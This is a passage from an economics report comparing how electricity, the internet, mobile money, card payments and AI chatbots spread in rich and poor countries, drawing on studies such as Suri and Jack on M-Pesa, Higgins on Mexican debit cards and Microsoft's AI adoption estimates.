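Nearly every household wanted a connection if it was free, but only about a quarter took one at a discount of more than half. Researchers estimated from these choices that households valued a connection at roughly $150 on average. Supplying one cost more than $650, even with the savings from connecting a whole community at once.

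Households may have valued a connection at more than they would pay for it. A family with no savings or access to credit may turn down a good investment, particularly if it has only eight weeks to find the money. Unreliable power also made the offer less attractive. About a fifth of the transformers had a long blackout during the study, and these blackouts lasted four months on average.

Lee and colleagues found no meaningful effects on households' economic, health or educational outcomes about 16 and 32 months after they were connected. Three years may be too short for benefits such as better schooling to affect incomes. Most of the newly connected households also got their connections free, and households willing to pay might have had more use for the power. The study covered homes, so it can't show what reliable electricity would do for a factory or a hospital.

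Still, the results cast doubt on the idea that connecting poor households will quickly raise their incomes. Households can use a connection immediately for lighting and phone charging, but earning money from it usually takes equipment, customers and credit, none of which came with the connection.

### Internet use in rich and poor countries

The internet has spread much faster than electricity did. According to the World Bank, the share of the world's people who use it rose from 16% to over 70% in two decades. ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, puts the share at 76%, or 6.3 billion people, in 2026 (ITU, 2026). But it also reports that the share is still far lower in low-income countries than in high-income ones.

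| Measure, 2026 | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| People using the internet | 93% | 32% |
| People aged 10 and over who own a mobile phone | over 95% | 57% |
| People within reach of 5G | 86% | 4% |
| Monthly data per mobile broadband subscription | 20 GB | 3.4 GB |

Internet use in the United States passed 32% in about 1998 or 1999, so low-income countries as a group have a usage lag of about 27 years, by the same measure that put Uruguay 41 years behind in electricity. This lag is much longer than the published averages for the internet, partly because it leaves out middle-income countries and partly because much more time has now passed since the internet was invented.

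The 32% does not show how quickly internet use is growing. World Bank figures published shortly before had less than a quarter of people in low-income countries online, and a rise of more than seven points in a year seems unlikely. ITU revises its estimates for earlier years as new data come in, and this time it raised the number of people online worldwide in 2025 from 6 billion to 6.1 billion. The countries in the low-income group also change from year to year.

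Counting users greatly understates the difference in internet use between rich and poor countries. The share of people online is 2.9 times as high in high-income countries, and mobile data use per subscription is 5.9 times as high. If subscriptions per person differ by about as much as the share of people online, mobile data use per person is about 17 times as high. The ratio for all internet traffic is probably higher, because people in rich countries also use far more fixed broadband.

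### Covered by a network but not online

Most people who are offline live within range of a mobile broadband signal. The GSMA, the trade body for mobile operators, distinguishes a *coverage gap* (people outside any mobile broadband signal) from a *usage gap* (people within range of one who do not use mobile internet). At the end of 2025, the usage gap was 3.1 billion people, according to GSMA (2026), while the coverage gap was about 300 million.

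The GSMA counts people who use mobile internet on their own device, who made up 59% of the world's population. ITU's share is much higher because it includes people who share a phone or go online in some other way. The GSMA also uses the whole population as its base, so the usage gap includes small children. The usage gap therefore exaggerates how many people are cut off, but it is so much larger than the coverage gap that this hardly matters for the conclusion.

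In Africa, the share of people who have mobile internet coverage but don't use it grew as networks expanded. TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens* reports that the share without coverage fell from 41% in 2015 to 9% in 2024, while this usage gap rose by nearly 20 percentage points to 64%. These figures imply that mobile internet use rose from about 14% to 27% of all Africans, but only from about 24% to 30% of those with coverage. Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa* (2026) reports nearly the same figures from a newer GSMA index, with 92% of Africans covered and 28% using mobile internet.

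The GSMA's surveys in low- and middle-income countries found that the price of a handset was the largest barrier to getting online, followed by a lack of digital skills. A typical entry-level smartphone in these countries cost $54 in 2024, up from $50 the year before, according to TelecomLead's *Affordable Smartphones Could Connect 2 bn More People*. That was about 16% of average monthly income, close to the GSMA's threshold for an affordable device. But for the poorest fifth of the population, who are most likely to be offline, an entry-level handset cost 44% of monthly income at the end of 2025, and 76% in sub-Saharan Africa.

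Users also have to pay for data. The median price of a basic mobile data plan has fallen to 1.2% of national income per head worldwide, below a common target of 2%. In the least developed countries, a United Nations category that overlaps with the low-income group, it is still 6.1%.

Handsets are becoming more expensive, partly because of AI. Memory cost more than twice as much in early 2026 as in the third quarter of 2025, and its price rose by another 80 to 90% in the second quarter of 2026. GSMA attributes the increase to demand from AI infrastructure and data centres, and reports that sales of phones under $100 have collapsed. The number of people who started using mobile internet had already fallen from 190 million in 2024 to 160 million in 2025. If memory prices stay high, building data centres for AI could delay the use of AI in poor countries.

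The GSMA estimates that almost 1.6 billion people in the usage gap could afford a $30 smartphone, and about 2.2 billion could afford a $20 one. The GSMA's members would gain from more customers, and people may not buy a phone just because they can afford it. In the Kenyan experiment, most households turned down even a heavily discounted electricity connection. Some people in the usage gap can't read well, find little in their own language or see no reason to go online, and a cheaper phone would not solve those problems.

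### Comparing the delays

Electricity and the internet both took decades to spread, but for different reasons at different times.

| Cause of delay | American factories, 1882–1929 | Homes in sub-Saharan Africa | Internet in poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the network | Moderate: large factories could generate their own power, but cheap grid power came only after about 1914 | Large: population growth has cancelled out most new connections | Now small: about 300 million people worldwide have no mobile broadband signal |
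| Cost to the user | Large: owners would have had to replace plants that still worked | Large: few households in the Kenyan experiment would pay even $171 | Large: a basic phone costs the poorest fifth 44% of a month's income |
| Reorganising work | Large: about 25 years from the first factories designed for group drive to the productivity surge | Unclear: the Kenyan study found no meaningful gains within 32 months, but it did not cover firms | Not visible in figures for coverage or numbers of users |

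These delays overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total. American manufacturers were waiting for cheap power while they were also waiting for their old plants to wear out. Governments and companies can shorten some delays more easily than others. In the Kenyan study, nearly every household that was offered a free connection took it, but there is no equally obvious way to get thousands of firms to redesign how they work.

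Access figures are a poor guide to economic change because they count everyone who passes a low threshold, however little electricity or internet they use. The figures also rise years before the largest gains, as they would have in American manufacturing between 1909 and 1919.

Much of the network that AI needs already exists. Anyone with a smartphone and a data plan can open a chatbot on the day it is released. But in low-income countries, where only about a third of people use the internet, the cost of phones and data will probably matter more than the quality of the AI system.

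The factories are a better guide to what happens after first use. A firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is much like the mill in Taftville, which used a new motor to turn its old shafts. The firm may reorganize its work faster than factories did, since software and job descriptions are cheaper to replace than brick buildings, but the history of the electric motor gives no way to estimate how much faster.

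## Mobile money and card payments: when poorer countries went first

Rich countries were the first to adopt electricity, the internet and payment cards. Mobile money is the best-known exception to this pattern. Nearly every household in Kenya uses it, while North America has no mobile money services. Cards and mobile money both replace cash, so comparing them helps show when a poorer country can adopt a technology first.

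### How mobile money works

Mobile money lets people store money in a phone account and send it to each other without a bank account. The best-studied service is Kenya's M-Pesa, which the mobile operator Safaricom launched in March 2007. *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (Suri and Jack, 2016) describes how it works.

1. A customer opens an account in a few minutes with an agent, typically a shopkeeper, petrol station or airtime seller who works on commission.
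2. The customer hands over cash, and the agent transfers the same amount of electronic money to the customer's phone account.
3. The customer sends some of it to another phone number by text message.
4. The recipient goes to a nearby agent and exchanges the electronic money for cash.

Safaricom keeps the matching cash in trust accounts at commercial banks. Many services, including M-Pesa, work through simple menus on basic phones without internet access (*Beyond SSO*, 2025).

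Mobile money agents have to keep stocks of both cash and electronic money. An agent who runs out of cash can't pay out withdrawals, and one who runs out of electronic money can't take deposits. Customers are therefore better off with several agents nearby, even if one would be enough on most days.

### Why it took off in Kenya

The Philippines and South Africa had mobile money services before Kenya. Kenya's M-Pesa grew out of a British aid project. Vodafone received £1 million to develop it and originally expected to offer small loans, but customers were more interested in sending money.

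Before M-Pesa, many Kenyans already used phone credit to send money. Someone in Nairobi could buy airtime and send it to a relative in a village, who then sold it to a neighbour for cash, often at a discount. With M-Pesa, the relative could get cash from an agent instead.

When M-Pesa started in Kenya, the alternatives were poor. The country had about 1,000 cash machines, and few bank branches outside the larger towns. By 2014 it had 110,000 mobile money agents.

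Regulators also didn't make Safaricom follow the rules for banks, because M-Pesa accounts paid no interest and offered no loans. Opening an account at a bank, which did have to follow those rules, could take weeks. Commercial banks lobbied the central bank to restrict M-Pesa and regulate it as a bank, but failed. They then asked for permission to use agents themselves, and got it in 2010.

Safaricom's size probably helped as well. It had most of Kenya's mobile customers, so a new user could reach most friends and relatives on the same network. Sharing a network still matters. In December 2025, transfers between customers of the same provider made up 21% of the value of all mobile money transactions, compared with only 4% for transfers between customers of different providers, according to the GSMA's annual survey, *The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026* (Storchi, 2026).

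### Registered accounts and active ones

The GSMA counts only services that are open to people without bank accounts and have agents outside bank branches and cash machines. This excludes phone apps for ordinary bank accounts, which is partly why rich countries seem to use so little mobile money. All 347 services that Storchi counted are in the six regions below.

| Region, 2025 | Registered accounts | Accounts used in the past 30 days | Share used in the past 30 days | Value of transactions |
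|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 1.2 billion | 341 million | 28% | $1.4 trillion |
| South Asia | 473 million | 110 million | 23% | $304 billion |
| East Asia and the Pacific | 455 million | 100 million | 22% | $277 billion |
| Middle East and North Africa | 86 million | 17 million | about 20% | $62 billion |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 58 million | 18 million | 32% | $39 billion |
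| Europe and Central Asia | 21 million | 6 million | about 30% | $9 billion |
| World | 2.3 billion | 593 million | 26% | $2.1 trillion |

Customers used just over a quarter of registered mobile money accounts in the past month, and only 39% in the past three months. Sub-Saharan Africa has nearly as many registered accounts as people, including children. Some people have accounts with several providers, and others sign up and then lose interest.

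Older figures for single countries have the same problem. *A software security review on Uganda's Mobile Money Services* (2025) gives a figure of 19.8 million users in mid-2015, about half the population. Roughly half of Ugandans were children at the time, so there were probably more "users" than adults, and the figure almost certainly counts accounts rather than people.

Surveys of people avoid this double counting. The World Bank's Global Findex has asked adults around the world about their finances roughly every three years since 2011. The latest edition, *The Global Findex Database 2025* (Klapper, Singer and colleagues, 2025), reports that about 40% of adults in each part of sub-Saharan Africa have a mobile money account. That is roughly 300 million people, much closer to the number of active accounts than to the number of registered ones.

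Findex and the GSMA give very different figures for mobile money in Latin America. ITIF (2025), an American think tank, cites a Findex figure of at least 37% of adults, which would be over 180 million people, while the GSMA counts only 58 million registered accounts. Findex presumably includes phone wallets that have no agents, so its figure for Latin America is a poor guide to the use of services like M-Pesa.

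Neither source gives a full breakdown by income group, but the GSMA's country ratings suggest that poorer countries are ahead of richer ones, reversing the usual order. The ratings combine the number of accounts with access to agents. In 2025 two low-income countries moved up, Burkina Faso to "very high" and Burundi to "high". Malaysia reached only "medium", and the far richer United Arab Emirates reached "low".

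Poor countries went first in mobile money but still lag in finance generally. Fewer than half of adults in low-income economies have an account of any kind, compared with 79% worldwide, according to Visa's *Technology driving financial inclusion*. In 2024, mobile money was the only formal account for almost 190 million adults in low- and middle-income countries.

### Did M-Pesa reduce poverty?

The most famous estimate, from Suri and Jack, is that M-Pesa lifted 194,000 Kenyan households, about 2% of the total, out of extreme poverty. They surveyed 3,000 households in 2008 and went back to them several times, most recently in 2014.

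Comparing people who use M-Pesa with people who don't would have been misleading, because users tend to be richer and better educated. Suri and Jack instead compared households by how many agents had opened within a kilometre of them between 2008 and 2010. Their basic equation is

$$y_{ij} = \alpha + \beta\,\Delta A_{ij} + \phi X_{ij} + \gamma_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is an outcome in 2014, such as consumption, for household $i$ in location $j$. $\Delta A_{ij}$ is the increase in the number of nearby agents, and $X_{ij}$ is the age and gender of the household head. The term $\gamma_j$ restricts the comparison to households in the same location, an administrative area of about 3,000 households. The coefficient $\beta$ is the effect of one more nearby agent.

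This works only if agents did not choose places that were already about to do well. Suri and Jack argue that they didn't, because Safaricom received so many agent applications that it approved them without studying local conditions. In their tests, the growth in agents was not related to most household characteristics in 2008 or to food consumption before the agents arrived.

| Effect of one more agent within a kilometre | All households | Households headed by women |
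|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person in 2014 | +1.2% | +3.1% |
| Growth in consumption per person, 2008–2014 | −0.3 points (indistinguishable from zero) | +1.4 points |
| Share living on less than $1.25 a day in 2014 | −0.7 points | −1.5 points |

The figure of 194,000 is a rough estimate. Households gained an average of 4.7 agents, and at an estimated 0.7 percentage points per agent, extreme poverty fell by about 3.3 points. Suri and Jack multiplied this fall by the number of households in Kenya, excluding Nairobi, the north and a further 17% to allow for households they had lost track of. The result implies that they counted about 5.9 million households.

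They describe the figure as a lower bound because they assumed no effect on the households they left out. But the 0.7 has a standard error of 0.2, which alone gives a range of very roughly 85,000 to 300,000 households.

### Objections to the estimate

The main reason for doubt is that consumption did not grow faster, on average, between 2008 and 2014 in households that gained more mobile money agents nearby. These households consumed more in 2014, but some of the difference may have existed from the start. The poverty estimate also compares households in 2014, so it doesn't track people as they leave poverty. The case for an effect is much stronger for households headed by women, because their consumption did grow faster.

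Gubbins (2017), in *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study*, points out that consumption in households headed by men seems, if anything, to have grown more slowly where there were more mobile money agents. Men may have been sending more money to women. That could still be valuable, since most households headed by women have only one parent, but it would be more redistribution than growth.

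Gubbins also notes that almost two-thirds of the original sample was urban, more than twice the national share. The survey left out the far north and places that had no agent in 2008, and by 2014 it had lost 35% of its original households outside Nairobi. Suri and Jack got similar results for consumption and poverty in villages where they had lost only 17% of households, which makes the losses less worrying.

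Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere (2019), in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?*, are much more hostile. They make six objections:

- Many small businesses fail. In one Kenyan survey, 46% closed within a year.
- New traders take customers from existing ones.
- M-Pesa makes it easier to borrow and gamble.
- Much of the profit goes to foreign shareholders.
- Fast transfers help only people whose relatives have money to send.
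- The study had no proper control group, and agents may have gone to richer places.

The strongest objection seems to be that some traders may have gained by taking customers from others. Suri and Jack compared people who had more M-Pesa agents nearby with people who had fewer. If a woman near several agents opened a stall and took customers from a trader further from the agents, her gain and the other trader's loss would both make M-Pesa look better.

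The 55% of households that gained no agents nearby served as a comparison group, so it is too strong to say there was no control group. Suri and Jack measured consumption in 2014, after many businesses would already have failed, which makes business failure a weaker objection than it seems. Debt is a stronger objection because some of its costs could come later. More than 20% of adults in Kenya, Ghana and Uganda borrowed from their mobile money provider in 2024.

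Suri and Jack's earlier finding, that M-Pesa protects people from bad luck, has held up better. When households without access to it lost a job or a harvest, their consumption fell by 7% on average, while households with access saw no fall. Those with access received more money from more people, some of them far away. Other researchers repeated the analysis and got similar results. So M-Pesa probably helped many poor households, but the estimate of 194,000 is too uncertain to use as a benchmark for other technologies.

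### Why it stalled elsewhere

Mobile money has failed even in places where many people were poor and had phones. In South Africa, the operators Vodacom and MTN both closed their services around 2016. Suri and Jack attribute this to high operating costs and to the large number of people who already had bank accounts. M-Pesa was much less useful to someone with a bank card and a cash machine nearby.

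Regulation was a bigger obstacle in other countries, where operators had to partner with a bank and meet the requirements for bank accounts. Nigeria's central bank kept mobile operators from running mobile money themselves for over a decade, and subsidiaries of MTN and Airtel got full licences only in 2022. In India, Vodafone launched M-Pesa with a partner bank in 2013 and closed it in 2019. Indian rules made it difficult to withdraw cash from a phone account without involving a bank, which removed much of what Kenyans liked about the service.

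Uganda had almost the opposite experience. MTN launched its service there in March 2009, and the central bank issued guidelines only in 2013, when mobile money was already popular.

Governments can also make an established service less attractive by taxing it. Ghana introduced a tax on electronic transfers in 2022 and abolished it in 2025. Also in 2025, Mali began taxing withdrawals, and Senegal taxed transfers and payments to shops.

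A payment service is less useful when several operators divide the market and their customers can't easily pay each other. Safaricom avoided this problem by dominating its market, but a dominant operator may be able to charge more. *A Cross-Country Evaluation of Sentiment Toward Digital Payment Systems in Africa* (2026) lists high fees among the barriers to adoption.

Agent networks are also difficult to start because agents need customers to earn commission, and customers need agents to get cash. Operators have to pay for the network before it has much business, and many agents become inactive. Of the 30 million registered agents worldwide in 2025, only 11 million were active in a typical month.

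### Cards and the two-sided problem

Payment cards spread in the usual order, reaching rich countries first. About 87% of adults in high-income countries have a debit card, compared with about half of adults worldwide, according to the data-graphics site Voronoi. This implies that about 40% of adults outside high-income countries have one. In low-income countries the share must be below half, because a debit card requires an account and fewer than half of adults there have an account.

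Debit card adoption rose from 34% to 59% in the United States between 1998 and 2004, and from 41% to 67% in China between 2011 and 2017. If adoption rose steadily between those dates, China reached both 41% and 59% about 11 years after the United States. The comparison is rough because the American figures cover households and the Chinese figures cover adults.

Electronic payments have grown quickly in poorer countries, and not only through cards. The share of adults in developing economies who made or received a digital payment rose from 35% in 2014 to 57% in 2021, according to the World Bank's *Global Findex Database 2021 survey headline findings*. These payments include mobile money and wages paid into a bank account.

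Cards are useful only if shops accept them, and shops have little reason to get a card terminal if few customers have cards. M-Pesa largely avoided this problem at first. Economists call a market like the one for cards two-sided. Suppose a terminal costs a shop $30 a month and each customer with a card adds $1 to its monthly profit. The shop then gains from a terminal only if more than 30 customers have cards. A town can therefore get stuck with few cards and few terminals, even though both shops and customers would gain from having more of both.

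Someone who receives money through M-Pesa can turn it into cash the same day, so the service was useful before any shop accepted it. Payments to shops came later. They grew by 42% in 2025, to $155 billion, but were still only about 7% of the value of all mobile money transactions. Klapper and colleagues found that in every region, the most common reason people gave for not paying shops electronically was that they were used to cash.

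### An experiment in Mexico, more or less

Mexico's government accidentally created a good test of the two-sided problem between 2009 and 2012, when it gave about one million debit cards to poor urban families who already received cash benefits through the Prospera programme. In *Financial Technology Adoption*, Higgins (2024) used the timing of the rollout to study what happened to shops and to everyone else.

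The government had already been paying the benefits into bank accounts, but families had to visit a branch to withdraw the money. The cards reached different places at different times, in an order unrelated to earlier banking trends there, so Higgins could compare places that had received the cards with places still waiting for them. He also had central bank records of every card terminal in the country.

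In the median town, the share of households with a card rose from 36% to 54% in about a week. Supermarkets did not respond, because nearly all of them already took cards. Only 26% of urban corner shops took cards before the rollout.

| Outcome | Change relative to places still waiting for cards |
|---|---|
| Corner shops with a card terminal, first two months | +3% |
| Corner shops with a card terminal, after two years | +18% |
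| Debit cards held by other customers, after about six months | +19% |
| Debit cards held by other customers, after two years | +28% |
| Sales of corner shops, over five years | +6% |

The increase in terminals is smaller than it may look, since an 18% rise from 26% would mean that about 31% of corner shops had one. Yet it seems to have led many other people to get cards. A year after the rollout, about 63% of households in the median town had a card. The United States and China each took about six years to make a similar gain without such a push.

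Higgins's findings fit better with people getting cards because shops had started taking them than because they had heard about them from neighbours. The effect was larger where families receiving benefits did less of their shopping in supermarkets, but there was no clear difference between places with more and less social contact.

Most of the measurable gains went to people who were not poor. The richest fifth of households moved about 13% of their supermarket spending to corner shops. Corner shops' profits rose by 19%, according to the research group Innovations for Poverty Action, but supermarkets lost about as much in sales as corner shops gained. Like the electricity connections in Kenya, the cards spread quickly once someone else paid for them, but the incomes of the families who received them didn't change. Those families did save more.

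Higgins also asked owners of corner shops in similar towns without the rollout how a terminal would affect their profits. Only 11 to 16% expected a larger gain than shops in the rollout had made. Some were probably right to expect less, because few of their customers had cards. Others seem to have underestimated how many new customers a terminal would attract.

### Pix and UPI

India and Brazil found a cheaper way around the two-sided problem. The National Payments Corporation of India launched the Unified Payments Interface (UPI) in 2016, and Brazil's central bank launched Pix in 2020. Both move money between accounts at different banks within seconds. A shop doesn't need a card terminal, because customers can scan a printed QR code with their phones. In the invented example above, the terminal's monthly cost would fall from $30 to almost nothing, so a shop would gain from the first customer.

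Brazil's central bank required large banks to offer Pix and made it free for individuals. By 2024, Brazilians were making more payments with Pix than with credit and debit cards combined. India has barred fees on most UPI payments to shops since 2020. In August 2025, people there made about 20 billion UPI payments, roughly 14 per person.

These countries did have cards. Higgins notes that India's government distributed 190 million debit cards between 2014 and 2016, just before UPI took off. Brazil already had a large card industry. But India mostly skipped the stage in which small shops buy terminals and customers get used to paying by card.

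This can make measures of delay misleading. If economists measured the usage lag by card payments per head, India would look far behind the United States and might seem to be falling further back. It would look very different if they counted all electronic payments.

UPI and Pix also depend on users having a bank account or something close to one, which Kenya's poorest households lacked in 2007. India's government had spent years getting people to open accounts, but many of those accounts remained idle. In 2024, 16% of Indian account owners had no active account, compared with an average of 4% in other low- and middle-income economies.

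### When countries leapfrog

*Leapfrogging* means adopting a newer technology without first building the older one it replaces. Mobile phones are the classic example. Landlines reached under 2% of adults across much of sub-Saharan Africa, according to the blog Under Development, but about half of adults were using mobile networks within two decades.

The payment systems suggest four conditions that make leapfrogging more likely. They fit Kenya best.

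| Condition | M-Pesa in Kenya | Mobile money in South Africa | UPI in India | Pix in Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People already own a cheap device that can run it | Yes: a basic phone | Yes | Mostly: usually a smartphone | Mostly: usually a smartphone |
| The older technology is weak | Yes: few branches or cash machines | No: many people had bank accounts | Partly: many cards, few terminals | No: cards were common |
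| It removes one constraint that was holding people back | Yes: sending cash over long distances | Only for people without bank accounts | Yes: the cost of accepting cards | Yes: slow or costly payments |
| The regulator allows it | Yes: despite lobbying by banks | Partly: operators worked with banks | Yes: with strong official backing | Yes: the central bank built it |

Brazil shows that incumbents don't have to be weak if the regulator is willing to force established banks to take part. Forcing them goes beyond permissive regulation and requires a fairly capable government. Four cases are too few to show which conditions matter most, especially since three of them are well known because they succeeded.

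The condition about devices excludes many of the people who would benefit most. In low- and middle-income economies, 31% of adults without any financial account don't own a mobile phone either. In sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, the share is about half.

Leapfrogging also has limits. M-Pesa spared Kenya from building thousands of bank branches, but it still needed a mobile network, banks to hold the money, and tens of thousands of people to hand out cash in shops. A chatbot can run on a phone that someone already owns, but whether AI meets the other conditions is a separate question.

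## AI use recorded in logs and web traffic

People in developing countries started using AI chatbots within months of people in rich ones, but a much smaller share of them use one today. Most country-level evidence comes from records that software collects automatically, such as logs of the websites people open on Windows computers, counts of visits to ChatGPT, and saved conversations. These records cover more countries than surveys do and appear sooner, but they come from a few companies, whose users may not resemble everyone else.

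### Microsoft's estimates for the Global North and South

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period, and compares the "Global North" with the "Global South", roughly the advanced and the emerging economies. The 2025 figures below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), and those for early 2026 come from its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Microsoft released the latest figures in September 2026, in a report on 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). Nam (2026), in *[Graphic News] S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption*, gives the main results.

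| Period | Global North | Global South | World | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 15.1% | 9.8 points | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 16.3% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 17.8% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 18.8% | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

Countries differ far more than these averages do. The United Arab Emirates leads with 73.3%, followed by Singapore with 64.3%. The United States has most of the leading AI companies but ranks 21st, with 33.0%, according to *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Adoption is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

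Most people who use AI live in the South, even though only 16.2% of working-age people there use it. Judging from the world averages, the South has about 80% of the world's working-age people, which gives it more than two-thirds of the users. The world has roughly 5.3 billion people of working age, which puts the total number of users at about a billion.

### Is the gap widening?

Microsoft describes the divide as widening, and it clearly is in percentage points, but the ratio of the North's usage rate to the South's has barely changed. It rose from 1.75 to 1.79 and then slipped to 1.78, and the last change could be due to rounding. In the first quarter of 2026 the North gained more than twice as many percentage points as the South, but it started from a higher level, so the growth rates were closer. Users per head grew by 11% in the North and 9% in the South.

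The choice of measure also changes which countries' AI use seems to be growing fastest. In the second half of 2025, the ten countries with the largest gains in percentage points all had high incomes. When Microsoft ranked countries by percentage growth since the first half of 2025, Laos, Kyrgyzstan, Vietnam and Cambodia all made the top 15. AI use in Laos grew by 31%, from about 6.0% to 7.8%. In Norway it grew by only 7%, but that was a gain of 3.3 points.

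The gap in percentage points between richer and poorer countries widens early on even if the poorer ones follow exactly the same path a little later, so a widening gap doesn't show that they are on a worse path. In an invented example, two countries follow the same S-curve up to a ceiling of 80%, one always two years behind the other. The gap is 12 points when the leader is at 22%, grows to 20 when the leader reaches 50%, and shrinks to 6 when the leader reaches 76%. The ratio of the leader's percentage to the follower's falls from 2.3 to 1.6 to 1.1.

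If the South had been following the North's curve at a fixed delay towards a shared ceiling of 90%, the ratio should have fallen from 1.75 to about 1.68 by the second quarter of 2026. The actual ratio hasn't fallen, which suggests that the South is on a slower path or heading for a lower ceiling. The evidence is weak because the difference amounts to less than one percentage point of the South's population and there are only four observations.

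A usage lag is harder to work out, but Microsoft's figures put a lower limit on it. American use grew by 25% between October 2024 and the second half of 2025, when it reached 28.3%, so it was about 22.6% in October 2024. The South's was still only 16.2% in the second quarter of 2026, which puts the South more than a year and a half behind the United States. The lag can't be much more than three and a half years, because OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022.

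### From Windows computers to whole countries

*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how Microsoft's researchers use data from Windows computers to estimate AI use in whole populations. Microsoft can't observe most of the people in these estimates.

1. They take Windows users who share diagnostic data and calculate how many visit any of 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. They leave out people with less than 90 minutes of recorded activity in a month.
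2. In countries where unusually few users share data, they blend the result with the world average. If the sharing rate is half the average, the world figure gets half the weight.
3. They multiply the result by an estimate of how many people have a PC or tablet.
4. They add phone users, assuming that AI use divides between phones and computers in the same way as web traffic in general.

The last step uses a simple formula. If $d$ is the share of people who use AI on a computer and $r$ is the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, the total share is

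$$S = d + rd - d \cdot rd$$

The final term avoids double-counting people who use AI on both a computer and a phone. If 8% of people use AI on a computer and mobile traffic is 1.5 times desktop traffic, the estimate is 8 + 12 − 1, or about 19%. More than half of that comes from an assumption about phone use that Misra and colleagues admit is hard to check. The formula also treats phone use and computer use as unrelated. People who use AI on one device are probably more likely to use it on the other, so the estimate is likely slightly too high.

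Some of the other adjustments probably make the gap between rich and poor countries look smaller than it is. The blending lowers estimates mostly in parts of Europe, where use tends to be above the world average. The formula for computers raises estimates for the poorest countries. It gives the country with the fewest devices per person a value of 10%, even if only 2% of people there have one. Misra and colleagues chose this floor to avoid unrealistically low estimates, but a low estimate might be right for a very poor country.

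Phone use could bias the results in either direction. Where a country's ratio of mobile to desktop traffic is more than 1.8 times the regional average, the researchers use the regional average instead, which lowers the estimate in places where people rely most on phones. Kenya's estimated share, for example, is only 8%, even though nearly every household there uses mobile money. Windows logs may be a poor way to study a country where people mostly go online by phone.

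Many of the poorest countries don't have an estimate of their own. Misra and colleagues had enough data for 111 of the 147 economies and gave the others a regional average. Nigeria and Niger therefore both have a share of 8.71%, although Nigeria's income per head is about two and a half times Niger's. Burundi, Eritrea and Ethiopia all have 6.37%. Few people in Burundi are online, so that figure would mean that 55% of its internet users use AI, a higher share than in France.

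The ranking of countries is more believable than the exact percentages. The estimates rise with income per head (a rank correlation of 0.83), and people in several poorer countries with high estimates also search Google for "ChatGPT" unusually often. Trends over time are also more reliable than levels, because they depend mainly on activity on Windows computers and less on the adjustment for phones.

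### Six years for the internet, five months for ChatGPT

According to the World Bank, developing countries reached 3% internet use six years after developed countries did, but reached 3% ChatGPT use only five months after them. This is the best evidence that AI has arrived in poorer countries much sooner than earlier technologies did.

AI's five-month lag is short partly because ChatGPT needed only a web browser, which billions of people already had. The five months don't include the decades that developing countries had already spent getting connected to the internet.

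The 3% threshold is also very low. A five-month lag at 3% is compatible with Microsoft's figures, which put the South at least a year and a half behind the United States at about 16% use. The two comparisons use different groups of countries and different measures of use, so the exact increase in the lag means little. But the lag should be longer at higher levels of use if use is growing more slowly in poorer countries, as it did with electricity.

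In these comparisons, "developing countries" mostly means middle-income ones. In April 2025, middle-income countries supplied over 40% of ChatGPT's traffic, and low-income countries less than 1%, according to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025). Brazil, India, Indonesia and Vietnam were among the largest users. Middle-income countries had supplied half of the traffic within six months of ChatGPT's launch, so their share had, if anything, fallen by April 2025.

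Low-income countries have roughly 8 or 9% of the world's people, so their traffic per person was less than about an eighth of the world average. Their share had been just as small a year earlier, in March 2024, when they accounted for less than 1% of visits to generative AI websites, according to research cited in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026). The five-month lag therefore describes countries like Brazil and India fairly well, but it gives almost no information about Chad or Malawi.

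### Access or demand?

Poor countries may use less AI because few people there are online, or because those who are online have less use for it. Microsoft's figures for the first quarter of 2026 suggest that internet access accounts for a little over half of the difference between rich and poor countries.

| Share of people | Global North | Global South | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% | 1.10 |
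| Using the internet | 90.1% | 65.7% | 1.37 |
| With basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% | 1.45 |
| Using AI | 27.5% | 15.4% | 1.79 |

Dividing AI users by internet users gives about 31% in the North and 23% in the South, a ratio of 1.30 instead of 1.79. Dividing by people with digital skills lowers the ratio to 1.23. The calculation is rough because the AI figures cover people of working age and the internet figures cover a wider population. Microsoft also uses data on devices and internet access to estimate AI use, so some of the relationship between internet access and AI use comes from the estimation method.

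Misra and colleagues argue that the main barrier to AI use is internet access. In the 15 economies with the lowest internet use, among those with their own estimates, only 9% of working-age people used AI, compared with 17% across all 111 economies. Among people who were online, however, the share was 23%, slightly above the 20% average elsewhere. In Pakistan, 10% of working-age people used AI, compared with 33% of those online. In Zambia, the shares were 12% and 34%.

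These figures show demand for AI in some poor countries, but they probably overstate how much better access would increase AI use. Where few people are online, those who are tend to be richer, better educated and more urban than the rest of the population. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that people who come online later may take up AI more slowly. They also compare against every other country with enough data, including many middle-income ones. In France, 45% of people online used AI.

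The traffic data suggest the opposite for the poorest countries. Low-income countries have perhaps 3 or 4% of the world's internet users but generated less than 1% of ChatGPT's traffic, so their traffic per internet user was at most about a third of the world average. This doesn't directly contradict Misra and colleagues, because most low-income countries lack estimates of their own and so can't be among the 15. People there may also visit less often or prefer other chatbots. Still, the low traffic suggests that many people there would use little AI even if they were online.

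### The language penalty

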